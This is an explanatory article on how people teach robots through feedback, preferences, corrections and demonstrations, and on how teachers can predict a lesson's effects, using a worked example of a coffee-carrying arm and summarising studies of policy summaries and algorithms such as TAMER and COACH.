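# Teaching robots through feedback, preferences and corrections, and foreseeing what the teaching will change

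## What it means to teach a robot, and what the teacher cannot see

Teaching a robot means changing how it behaves by giving it praise, examples, choices or corrections instead of rewriting its software. The teacher is typically someone who uses the robot or works beside it, such as a householder or a therapist. They know the task but may know nothing about machine learning. Research began with programming by demonstration, in which a person shows a machine how to do a task, and has since expanded to many other kinds of teaching signal.

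Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, give the field its current definition. They set four conditions:

- At least one robot interacts with at least one person.
- The robot learns through this interaction or as a result of it, so that its performance on a given task improves over time.
- The person acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour.
- The robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the person's input.

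The last condition excludes a robot that learns from finished recordings, because the robot's actions can't change them. A kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it encounters an unfamiliar tool qualifies. Taken literally, the requirement that performance improves also excludes lessons that make a robot worse, but teachers most need warning about those lessons.

### Policy, reward and update

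A household robot arm carries mugs from a coffee machine to the far side of a desk, with an open laptop in between. The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it senses. Many times in a single run, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a small movement of the joints. In most recent robots the policy is a neural network, so nobody can read it the way a programmer reads code. A trajectory is the record of one run as a sequence of situations and actions. The same policy can produce a different trajectory when the laptop, the mug or a lamp is in a different place.

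Many robots plan their trajectories with a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour and that the robot tries to make as high as possible. The formula works on features, which are measurable properties of behaviour, such as the length of the path or the height of the mug. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, whose own example is an arm carrying a coffee mug, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) both use a weighted sum:

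R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is a trajectory, each φ is the value of one feature over that trajectory, and each θ is the weight on that feature. A negative weight makes the robot avoid the feature.

Suppose the arm's reward function has two features. The length of the path in metres has a weight of −1, and the number of seconds the mug spends above the laptop has a weight of 0. The arm can go straight across the desk or around the laptop. A lesson then changes the weight on the laptop feature from 0 to −0.5.

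| Route | Length | Time above laptop | Reward, old weights | Reward, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.8 m | 2 s | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Around the laptop | 1.1 m | 0 s | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Under the old weights the straight route scores higher, so the arm carries the coffee over the keyboard, but under the new weights it goes around. The update is this change from the old policy to the new one.

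The robot has to work out the weights from what people do. A standard method, which *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* applies to demonstrations, assumes that a person aims for high reward and sometimes misses. It makes the probability that the person demonstrates a given trajectory proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If the arm has only these two routes, a person with the old weights in mind would demonstrate the detour with probability 0.43, and a person with the new weights in mind with probability 0.67. A robot that starts with even odds between the two sets of weights and sees one demonstration of the detour would then give the new set a probability of about 0.61. If it plans with the more likely set, one demonstration is enough to change its route.

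The new weights apply on every desk, so a single lesson can have wide effects. Losey and colleagues point out that when a person corrects their robot arm to move closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table. But a lesson also has limits that the teacher may never suspect. In the example, the arm now counts two seconds above the laptop the same as one extra metre of path. On a crowded desk where the crossing again takes two seconds but the way round is 1.2 metres longer, the arm still carries the coffee over the laptop.

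Some robots have no explicit reward function. Instead, a learning program adjusts their policy directly, for instance by making it imitate recorded actions more closely. Here too, one signal can change the robot's behaviour in scenes the teacher never saw.

### The kinds of teaching signal

A teaching signal is anything a person does that the robot uses to change its policy or its reward function. The main kinds are these:

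- Evaluative feedback grades behaviour, as when the owner of the arm says "bad" after the mug crosses the laptop.
- A preference is a choice of the better of two or more behaviours, such as two routes across the desk.
- A correction changes what the arm was about to do or has just done, by a push, an edit to its path or a spoken instruction.
- A takeover is a correction in which the person steers the arm for a while and the recorded actions become training data.
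- A demonstration shows the robot the desired behaviour, often before it has tried the task itself.

When people can choose how to help a robot learn, they want to do more than this. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning: a cleaning robot that had to avoid furniture, and an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. After each of the six videos, they asked how the viewer would help the robot to learn better. The 204 answers included feedback, corrective advice, demonstrations, information ("provide a map with dirty area and furniture") and deliberate decisions to leave the robot alone. A learning program that accepts only a score after each run cannot use the map, and it may not register that the silence meant anything. The viewers could not intervene, so their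 answers show what people would like to do, not how they behave once a robot responds to them.

Hilpert and colleagues also draw on earlier findings that teachers use feedback to communicate the behaviour they want, while many learning programs treat it as a reward to collect. A person who says "good" might mean "you are getting closer", but the program may treat the word as a reason to repeat its last few movements.

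### How teaching differs from programming and factory training

A programmer writes the robot's rule, or large parts of it, and can inspect and test it before anyone uses the robot. In factory training, engineers collect many examples, train a policy on them, and can measure the result before they ship it. Teaching happens later, on a robot already in somebody's kitchen. The teacher has little time, gives only a handful of signals, and has no test scenes to run afterwards.

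Baraka and colleagues argue that programming or training robots in advance will not be enough for homes and other unstructured places, because the robots will meet situations their makers did not foresee and will always need tuning to personal preferences. Others hope that a sufficiently large model, trained on enough data, will work out of the box. Baraka and colleagues reply that large language models learn from trillions of samples, and that a robot recording 30 frames a second would need more than 1,000 years to approach that number. They concede that a large fleet of robots could shorten this time. Their argument from preferences is harder to rebut. A general model could well learn that coffee ruins electronics, but no amount of data from other homes will show whether a particular owner minds the robot carrying a mug over an old laptop that no longer works.

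Robots also differ in when they learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) sorts teaching systems by how closely updates follow the teaching. Some robots do not learn from the session at all. Others update once after the session ends, at intervals during it (for example, after each subtask), or continuously. Some robots combine these, adjusting their grip immediately and their route planning overnight. If a person corrects the arm at breakfast and sees no change by the second mug, the lesson may have failed or may not have taken effect yet.

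### The communication loop

*How to Understand Your Robot*, a short 2021 paper by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, describes teaching as a loop with three tasks for the person. The person learns what the robot can and cannot do, gives a signal suited to that behaviour, and then learns what the new candidate behaviour is and compares it with the old. The loop repeats for as long as the teaching goes on.

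For the mug arm, this would mean that the owner watches it on several desks before correcting it, because an owner who has only seen it cross an empty desk does not know that it ignores laptops. The owner then pushes the arm away from the laptop and watches it again, on the same desk and on others, to see what has changed.

Booth and colleagues criticize research for concentrating on how a robot should learn from feedback, preferences or corrections, while treating the person as an oracle, a source that can give "an assessment of any behavior at any time with perfect knowledge". They repeat the criticism in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, a 2022 review of 35 papers. Watching a robot takes time, and people find movements unlike those of humans or animals hard to learn, but the oracle assumption presumes that a brief look is enough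 to teach the robot well. Two versions of a behaviour may differ too little for a person to notice, or appear in scenes too different to compare. Someone who has seen only successes, or only failures, gets a skewed idea of the robot's competence. Booth and colleagues argue that neglecting how people come to understand the robot makes them worse teachers and the robot a worse collaborator.

An oracle, a simulated teacher that always gives the right answer, lets engineers compare learning programs easily and repeat an experiment exactly. But a method that succeeded with an oracle can run into trouble when its teacher is a tired person in a kitchen. Baraka and colleagues still had to recommend that researchers treat humans "as humans, not oracles".

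Researchers have responded in two broad ways. Booth and colleagues want interfaces that guide the person through all three tasks. Losey and colleagues don't try to change how the person teaches, and instead build learning programs that tolerate imperfect corrections. The second approach asks less of people and helps when a push is clumsy, but it cannot help an owner who is mistaken about what the arm will do on other desks. That owner may push the arm exactly as intended and still be surprised by the result.

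### Three things a teacher may not know

A teacher may not know the robot's current policy, the rule by which a teaching signal changes it, or the policy that results. Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others.

The owner learns about the robot's current policy from samples of its behaviour. After watching it pass a closed laptop ten times, the owner still knows little about how it would pass an open one, or a phone. Better samples help, and an engineer with access to the software can test thousands of simulated desks, but the owner usually has only the runs that happen in daily life.

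The update rule is harder to observe, because the same signal can mean different things to different learning programs. A conventional robot arm treats a push as a disturbance. It may yield while the hand is on it, but then returns to its planned path. The arm that Losey and colleagues built treats the push as evidence about the reward function and changes the rest of its task. Words are just as ambiguous. When told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* adds the laptop to its features, widens that feature to cover all electronics, and drops a feature about a bowl that it judges irrelevant. A different program could add the laptop and change nothing else, and the speaker would not hear the difference.

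A single push can fit several lessons. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves the arm relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could explain the drag. They tested the problem with a cup beside the laptop and corrections they generated themselves. None of the learning models they compared could work out from the robot's movements alone that the correction was about the laptop. The models instead learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. Until somebody moved the laptop, an owner who saw the arm avoid that area could reasonably think it had learned to avoid the laptop itself.

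When teachers don't know how a robot will use a signal, Booth and colleagues expect them to guess from their experience of humans, animals, video-game characters or other robots. Such analogies can lead people to see learning where there is none. Dallas and colleagues examined 20 papers on robot teaching, including some studies in which the robot did not learn at all. In three of those studies, scripted movements, gaze and prompt responses were enough to make people adapt their teaching by exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing, which had no effect on the robot's later behaviour. A robot's responsiveness is therefore poor evidence that it has learned, though 20 papers from a single reference list cannot show how common the illusion is.

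Even a teacher who knew the old weights and the update rule exactly would be uncertain about the resulting policy, because someone would still have to work out what the new weights imply on each desk, as with the 1.2-metre detour. The owner can wait and watch, but a change may not show until the robot encounters a scene that reveals it, and by then the robot may have spilled coffee into the keyboard.

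### The gap

The gap between the behaviour a teacher expects after an update and the behaviour that results can be measured as the share of future scenes in which the teacher's forecast is wrong. Suppose the owner corrects the arm, then looks at pictures of 20 desks and predicts for each whether the mug will pass over the laptop or go round it. The arm then runs on all 20. If 6 forecasts are wrong, the gap is 6/20, or 0.3.

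The gap depends on which scenes are tested. They should resemble the ones the robot will meet, and there should be enough of them. If the 20 desks are a random sample, 6 misses give a gap of 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.54. The gap also depends on how many scenes the update affected. If the correction changed the arm's route on only 5 of the 20 desks, an owner who knew the old policy well and assumed nothing had changed would be wrong 5 times. Their gap would be 0.25, smaller than 0.3, even though they foresaw none of the lesson's effects. Counting misses separately for the scenes where behaviour changed reveals this, because the owner is wrong in all of them.

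A small gap between predicted and actual behaviour gives the teacher a chance to reject a bad update before it does any damage, but it does not mean that the robot behaves well. If an owner correctly predicts that the arm will go on carrying coffee over the laptop on all 20 desks, the gap is zero but the laptop is no safer. A gap can also be welcome, as when an owner expects the arm to avoid only laptops and is delighted to find that it now avoids phones too.

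## Finding out what the robot does before teaching it

Everyday use could take weeks to show what the mug-carrying arm does around a laptop. A policy summary avoids that wait by providing a small set of examples chosen to show how the policy behaves.

### Critical states

One way to choose examples is to look for moments when the robot's next action matters a lot. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call these moments critical states in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, and give the example of a self-driving car. On an empty motorway it makes little difference whether the car speeds up slightly or drifts to one side, but if the vehicle ahead slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down immediately.

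Their method finds these states from action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the robot's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. A state s is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and the mean run over all the actions available in s, and t is a threshold that the designer sets. The left side is the reward the robot would expect to lose by acting at random.

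Suppose the untaught arm's reward function has its old weights of −1 for path length and 0 for time above the laptop, plus a weight of −5 for the number of objects the arm knocks over. At the coffee machine, the arm can set off straight across the desk, to the left or to the right.

| Scene | Q, straight | Q, left | Q, right | Best minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desk | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.20 |
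| Open laptop in the way | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.20 |
| Vase in the way | −5.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.57 |

With a threshold of 1, the summary includes only the vase. The owner sees the arm steer around a vase and may conclude that it is careful with everything. The summary omits the laptop because the arm's reward function gives that scene the same value as an empty desk. Changing the laptop weight to −0.5 would send the arm around the laptop but raise the score only to 0.23, so the summary would still omit it. The rule measures what is at stake under the robot's reward function, which may not include what the owner cares about most.

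If a user thinks a situation is critical and the summary contains nothing like it, Huang and colleagues want the user to be ready to take control there. They tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, using hand-built sets of critical states. People trusted the policy much less when the set showed it making a wrong move. When the set lacked an important state, their ratings of the policy did not fall, and they took control only slightly more often. An owner is therefore likely to notice if the summary shows the arm hitting a vase, but could easily miss that it shows no laptops.

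A second experiment used two trained policies for a simulated car. Sixty people saw either ten critical states, a minute of ordinary driving or a random selection of states from each policy. The policies crashed at similar rates, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations. Only the people who saw critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. They also reported trusting the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant.

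The method needs a policy with action values, which a policy trained purely to imitate recorded actions lacks. As a substitute, Huang and colleagues propose treating a state as critical when the policy strongly prefers a few actions, but they found action values more reliable.

HIGHLIGHTS, a similar system by Amir and Amir, ranks states by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips of three Pac-Man players with different amounts of training ranked the players' ability more accurately than people who watched other selections of clips. But such clips tend to show a player performing well, and a teacher also needs to see where it struggles.

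### Scenes that reveal the objective

Another approach is to choose scenes from which a person can work out the robot's reward function, so that they can predict its behaviour in places they have never seen it. On an empty desk, the arm goes straight across however heavily its reward function penalises time above a laptop, so the owner learns nothing about that penalty. If the arm spends two seconds above a laptop to avoid a detour of 0.3 metres, the owner can infer that the penalty for one second above the laptop is no more than the penalty for 0.15 metres of extra path.

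Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, automated the choice of scenes for a simulated car. Their program models an observer who starts with many possible sets of weights and discards those that don't fit the car's behaviour. It then searches 21,216 traffic scenes for the ones that would leave this observer most confident in the true weights.

A perfect reasoner needed only one scene to work out the robot's weights, because every wrong set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences. In the most successful model, they reject a set of weights only when its path looks clearly different from the one they watched.

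The researchers recruited 191 people for the main experiment and 96 for follow-ups. After watching the examples, participants picked the car's path from four options in each of six new scenes. Examples chosen with the best model taught people more than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner, but not significantly more than randomly chosen scenes. The problem was that some people saw one-sided evidence. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, assumed that it always merged in front, and they predicted worse than people who had seen neither kind of merge.

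The researchers then made the program include every driving strategy at least once. The new selection beat random scenes with p = 0.049, which would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. The one-sidedness of the earlier selection is the more useful finding for a teacher. An owner should see the arm cross one obstacle and go around another, because seeing only detours could make it look more cautious than it is. Simply adding examples did not help, since the number of examples had almost no correlation with how well people predicted.

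### Summaries in words

A teacher can also ask questions about the robot's policy. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers them. The system labels recorded situations with true-or-false descriptions that people understand, such as "the stock feed is on". To answer "When do you inspect the part?", it searches for a short combination of descriptions that covers the situations in which the robot inspected the part.

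The owner of the arm could ask "When do you carry the mug straight across?" and get the answer "When there is no vase in the way". The answer summarizes many runs, and the owner might notice that it doesn't mention laptops. But the system can only answer with descriptions that somebody has supplied. Without a label for laptops, it could not mention them even if the arm avoided them every time.

Language models can write longer descriptions. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) ran software agents in simple grid worlds for 50 episodes each, turned every observation and action into text, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarize the patterns. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos and identified the agents from them at least as well. A few rules are enough to turn a grid-world scene into accurate text, but a camera view of a cluttered desk is much harder to describe, and if the caption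 leaves out the laptop, the summary will too. A language model can also describe a plausible pattern that the policy does not follow, although a comparison with summaries by six experts found no significant amount of this.

### Two theories of how people learn concepts

These methods select which examples a person sees. Booth and colleagues argue in their review of 35 papers that the order and layout of the examples matter too, drawing on two theories from psychology and education research.

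According to analogical transfer theory, people understand an unfamiliar thing by matching it to a familiar one. They find a possible match, line up the corresponding parts, and judge whether what they know about the familiar thing applies to the new one. Lining up the parts makes similarities and differences easier to see. In one study the review cites, novice negotiators learned more from comparing two cases than from studying them separately.

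An interface can therefore help by aligning its examples. Two runs of the arm are easier to compare when they are shown side by side with the same start and finish than when one is on a cluttered desk and the other on a tidy one. Summarizing two policies separately makes comparison harder still, and *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that the summaries can look alike even when one policy is far better.

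People will also draw analogies that nobody intended. Some delivery robots look like small cars but have wheels that let them move in any direction, so pedestrians who expect them to move like cars may be surprised when one slides sideways. Booth and colleagues suggest that designers choose a robot's appearance and movements to prompt a more accurate analogy.

Variation theory is based on the idea that people notice an aspect of something only once they have seen it vary, and it prescribes four steps. In this example, the owner needs to notice how the arm's policy treats laptops.

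| Step | What stays the same | What varies | What the owner watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repetition | Policy and desk | Nothing | The arm carries a mug over the same laptop three times |
| 2. Contrast | Desk | Policy | The arm's run beside a simulated run that goes around the laptop |
| 3. Generalization | Policy | Desk | The arm's runs with the laptop moved, a different mug and a brighter lamp |
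| 4. Fusion | Nothing | Policy and desk | Runs under both policies on many different desks |

Repetition shows the owner that the arm didn't cross the laptop by accident. Contrast then draws attention to the laptop, because the arm's treatment of it is the only difference between the two runs. An owner who went straight to varied desks might instead think the lamp or the size of the mug explained the arm's route. Generalization shows that the arm crosses laptops wherever they stand, and fusion prepares the owner for the varied conditions of ordinary use.

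None of the 35 papers followed this sequence. Huang and colleagues' critical states, for example, keep the policy fixed and vary the scene, so they start at generalization. Showing highlights of several policies side by side varies everything at once. Booth and colleagues report that Sequeira and Gervasio had trouble with this approach. Too much variation confused people about what an agent could do, while too little led them to overrate or underrate it. The review recommends the four steps to control the variation.

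The evidence for the sequence comes largely from classrooms. In one study, students who worked on more varied geometry problems needed less effort and applied what they learned more successfully to new problems. Teachers have also used variation theory for chemistry, vocabulary and Chinese characters. But Booth and colleagues ran no experiment with robots. A geometry teacher already knows which aspects of a triangle matter, whereas the designer of a robot interface has to decide what to vary, and variation theory provides no method for doing so. For example, if the arm's neural network responds to reflections on the desk, lessons about laptops will not reveal it.

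Following the order strictly may also not be necessary. Booth and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that people still learn when teachers ignore it, though less effectively. Someone who already knows what to look for can often skip contrast and start with generalization.

### What people learn from watching a robot move

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested how well people learn to predict a robot's movements from examples alone. They showed 25 people 13 videos of a robot arm reaching for a bottle in different places on a table. Before and after the videos, participants imagined how the arm would reach in six test situations and then chose the matching movement from three clips.

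The arm's movements were fairly human-like, and accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. Accuracy reached 84% in situations that had appeared in the videos, but did not improve for bottle positions at the edge of the range, which participants had not seen.

The researchers repeated the study with 24 new people and a less natural movement, in which the arm used its shoulder more and its wrist less. Accuracy rose from 34%, about the level of guessing, to 48%. Raising the number of examples from 13 to 21 or 29 did not help, and the group with 29 did worst. When one of the clips showed the more natural movement, people still chose it more often than the one they had just studied.

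Familiarity also had a physical risk, because seeing a robot behave predictably a dozen times can make people more confident than their knowledge justifies. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought safe. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and half of them were within reach of its arm.

Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023), in *Varying How We Teach*, tested whether contrasting examples would help where plain examples had failed. Their robot moved its joints one at a time, starting at the wrist. One group watched 14 videos of this movement. Another watched seven pairs of videos, each showing the wrist-first movement beside a shoulder-first movement, with the correct one labelled. A third group received no teaching. All 58 participants then tried to pick the wrist-first movement from three clips in each of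 six situations.

| Teaching | People | Correct overall | Correct in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2.0% | not given |
| Examples only | 19 | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Examples with contrast | 21 | 70.2% | 72.4% |

The overall advantage of contrast was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the advantage in new situations was (p = 0.01). Both tests were one-sided, and the second seems to treat two scores from the same person as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

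The test also favoured the contrast group. One of the wrong clips always showed the shoulder-first movement, which that group had already seen marked as wrong. Some of their advantage may have come from recognizing this clip and ruling it out. The study is still encouraging, because the contrast group did at least as well after seeing only half as many bottle positions.

Horter and colleagues tested the effect of adding contrast, but not the effect of the prescribed order. Testing the order would require giving two groups the same examples, with contrast before generalization for one group and after it for the other.

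### Lessons with tests

People often think they understand a robot when they don't, and a test can catch this before they start teaching it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) builds a course around this idea. Its robot delivers packages on a grid, where moving through mud is penalized three times as heavily as an ordinary move.

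The first demonstration shows the robot taking a two-move detour to avoid mud, so the learner can infer that the penalty for crossing mud is at least two moves. The learner might still expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour, so the next demonstration shows it driving straight through mud where a detour would take four extra moves. Together, the two demonstrations put the penalty between two and four moves.

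For each demonstration, the program estimates what the learner currently believes and looks for a scene where that belief would give the wrong prediction. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already chosen demonstrations this way, but without testing people during the course. In that study, people improved on the later ideas and got worse on the earlier ones, perhaps because the course moved too fast.

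In the 2024 version, the learner draws the path they expect the robot to take on a new map. After a wrong answer, the program shows the correct path, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and tests again. It also revises its estimate of what the learner believes.

Lee and colleagues measured regret, which is the reward of the robot's best path minus the reward of the path the learner drew. If the owner of the untaught mug arm predicts a detour with a reward of −1.1, but the arm goes straight across with a reward of −0.8, the regret is 0.3. This measure gives partial credit, since a slightly wrong path has less regret than a very wrong one. The full course reduced regret by 43% compared with a baseline.

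In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted online in August 2026, Narayan (2025) tried to improve the tests with another classroom technique. Mathematics students often remember more after explaining and correcting someone else's mistake. One group of learners saw a wrong path, usually the one that participants in earlier research had drawn most often, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one. A second group drew the path and explained their reasoning without seeing a mistake, and a control group only drew the path.

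All 39 participants learned about two grid-world robots from the same demonstrations and took a test immediately afterwards. Thirty returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers, in regret, or in how either measure changed between the tests.

The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, and the abstract presents this as better retention. With only eight to twelve people per group at the second test, chance could easily have produced the difference. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group. The experiment gives no good reason to add wrong examples to a robot's lessons, though it is too small to show that they don't work.

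The written explanations were more informative. Most people who gave them reasoned about costs and rewards, which is the assumption built into the programs that choose demonstrations. One participant, for example, decided that a detour to a reward was "not worth it". People who reasoned this way generally predicted the robot's behavior better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal, but only two people habitually copied.

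Learners in these courses have one large advantage over people teaching a robot at home. Lee and colleagues assume that learners know everything about the robot's task except the weights, so a learner knows that mud might matter and only has to work out how much. The owner of the mug arm may not know whether its reward function includes laptops. They would first have to find out what the arm takes into account, then how much weight it gives each thing.

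## Teaching with praise and criticism

An owner who finds that the mug arm crosses laptops can start by saying "good" or "bad" after each run. This evaluative feedback is easy to give. Knox and Stone (2009) note in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that people can judge behaviour they could never demonstrate, such as flying a helicopter or moving a robot with more joints than one person can steer. But the learning program still has to infer a lot, including which movement the person meant and how to interpret runs that get no comment.

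### From a word to an update

Most programs that learn from praise follow the same steps:

1. The robot acts, and the program records the situation and the action.
2. The person says a word or presses a button, and the program turns this into a number, usually +1 or −1.
3. The program works out which recent action the number refers to.
4. It changes a stored value for that action, and often for similar actions in similar situations.
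5. The robot uses the changed values to choose its next action.

Matching feedback to an action is hard because people react late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so about 18 actions fit into that window. Knox and Stone divide the feedback among recent actions according to the probability that each one prompted it. If every delay in the window is equally likely, each of the 18 actions gets about 5.5% of the feedback.

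Other programs assume a fixed delay, but the right value depends on the task and the person. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used just over one second. If the assumed delay is too short, an owner's praise for clearing the laptop may instead strengthen the way the arm puts down the mug.

### Three readings of the same signal

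Knox and Stone's program, TAMER, treats feedback as a score to predict. For each situation s and action a, it stores a predicted score Ĥ(s, a). When the person gives feedback h, it moves the prediction part of the way towards h:

new Ĥ(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted score. It does not add up the scores it might collect later, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has already considered the consequences.

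Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris by giving it feedback. By the third game it was clearing 66 lines on average, whereas a program that learned from the game's own score needed about 120 games to reach 50. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Advise, a method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced, treats feedback as a comment on whether the action was right. It assumes that each "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "rights" an action has received minus the number of "wrongs", then

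P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

An action with no comments has a probability of 0.5. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the robot's own estimates of which action is best, so it also needs a task that supplies rewards, such as points in a game.

MacGlashan and colleagues' program, COACH, treats feedback as a comment on whether the action was better than the robot's usual behaviour. The quantity it assumes the person is reporting is the advantage:

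A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the action value, here assuming the robot follows its current policy after action a. V(s) is the average of Q over the available actions, weighted by how often the robot takes each one. COACH doesn't calculate any of these values. It uses the person's number as the advantage and makes the action more likely if the number is positive or less likely if it is negative.

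Suppose the owner judges the arm by the new weights from the first example, which give the detour a reward of −1.1 and the straight route −1.8. The advantage of each route depends on what the arm usually does.

| Share of runs with a detour | Average reward, V | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the straight route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.73 | +0.63 | −0.07 |
| 50% | −1.45 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
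| 99% | −1.11 | +0.01 | −0.69 |

If the owner's feedback follows the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the arm's current average behavior, then as the arm adopts the detour, the owner will praise it less and criticize the straight route more harshly.

### What happens when the praise stops

Suppose the arm tries both routes while it is learning. The owner says "good" once after a straight run, before noticing the laptop, and then praises the detour four times. After the detour becomes routine, the owner says nothing more.

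The table shows what each program stores. TAMER uses a step size of 0.5, Advise uses C = 0.7, and COACH uses a step size of 2 with a policy that starts at even odds. The table also includes a version of TAMER that counts silence as a score of 0.

| Program | Stored value | Straight route, after the praise | Detour, after the praise | Detour, after one silent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Predicted score | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
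| TAMER, silence = 0 | Predicted score | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Advise | Probability of being right | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| COACH | Probability of taking the route | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If silence counts as 0, one quiet run pushes the detour's score below that of the straight route, and the arm goes back to crossing the laptop. The owner stopped praising because the lesson had worked, but the program counted the silence against the detour. The original TAMER skips the update when there is no feedback, since the person may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. Silence also leaves Advise's count unchanged. In COACH, a zero changes nothing either, which fits the advantage formula, because the formula predicts zero feedback once an action has become normal.

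TAMER can still go wrong when praise becomes weaker. If the owner later gives the detour two half-hearted "goods" worth 0.2 each, the detour's predicted score falls from 0.94 to 0.57 and then to 0.38, and the arm crosses the laptop again. Given the same praise, Advise would count two more "rights", and COACH would make the detour more probable.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on the TurtleBot. Using TAMER, they trained it with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was so much weaker than the earlier burst of rewards that it lowered the predicted score for staying.

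The same researchers taught the TurtleBot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used the fading praise that COACH was designed to handle. The trial shows that the method can work on a physical robot with a noisy camera, but it is weak evidence of how an untrained owner would do.

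### Do people grade improvement?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people adjust their feedback to the learner's usual behaviour by asking online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square by the shortest path that avoided some green squares. The researchers told each participant in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the participant watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" path, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. After each step, participants rated the dog on a scale from −50 to 50.

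| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the first "alright" step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised a step from a dog that had behaved badly and criticized the same step from the other dogs. A program that assumes each action has a fixed score, or is always right or always wrong, will struggle to learn from people who teach this way.

But the results don't fit COACH perfectly. When an "alright" dog takes its usual path, the advantage is zero, yet people rated the step at −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with the best path.

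COACH also depends on the teacher knowing what the robot usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) gives a similar proof for a variant. To give exactly that feedback, a person would have to know the robot's policy, but in practice they estimate it from the runs they watch. In the worked example, an owner who sees three detours in a row might reasonably stop praising the arm, thinking it has learned the detour. The arm would still cross the laptop in about one run out of eight.

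### When silence carries a message

Some people use silence deliberately, like the viewers in Hilpert and colleagues' study who chose to leave the robot alone. Dog trainers often give treats for correct behaviour and nothing for mistakes, so a missing treat works as mild criticism.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, counted how often people teach in this way. Their participants trained an on-screen dog to run towards a rat that could appear at any of 12 places. In the first two studies, whose volunteers included members of dog-training groups, the researchers classified 227 training sessions:

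- In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones.
- In 93 sessions, they usually responded to both.
- In 6 sessions, they usually punished wrong actions and ignored correct ones.
- In 3 sessions, they rarely responded at all.

The mix of reward and punishment differed between groups of participants. Paid online workers training the same dog used both in 85% of sessions and relied mainly on reward in only 14%. Replacing the picture of the dog with one of a robot made no significant difference.

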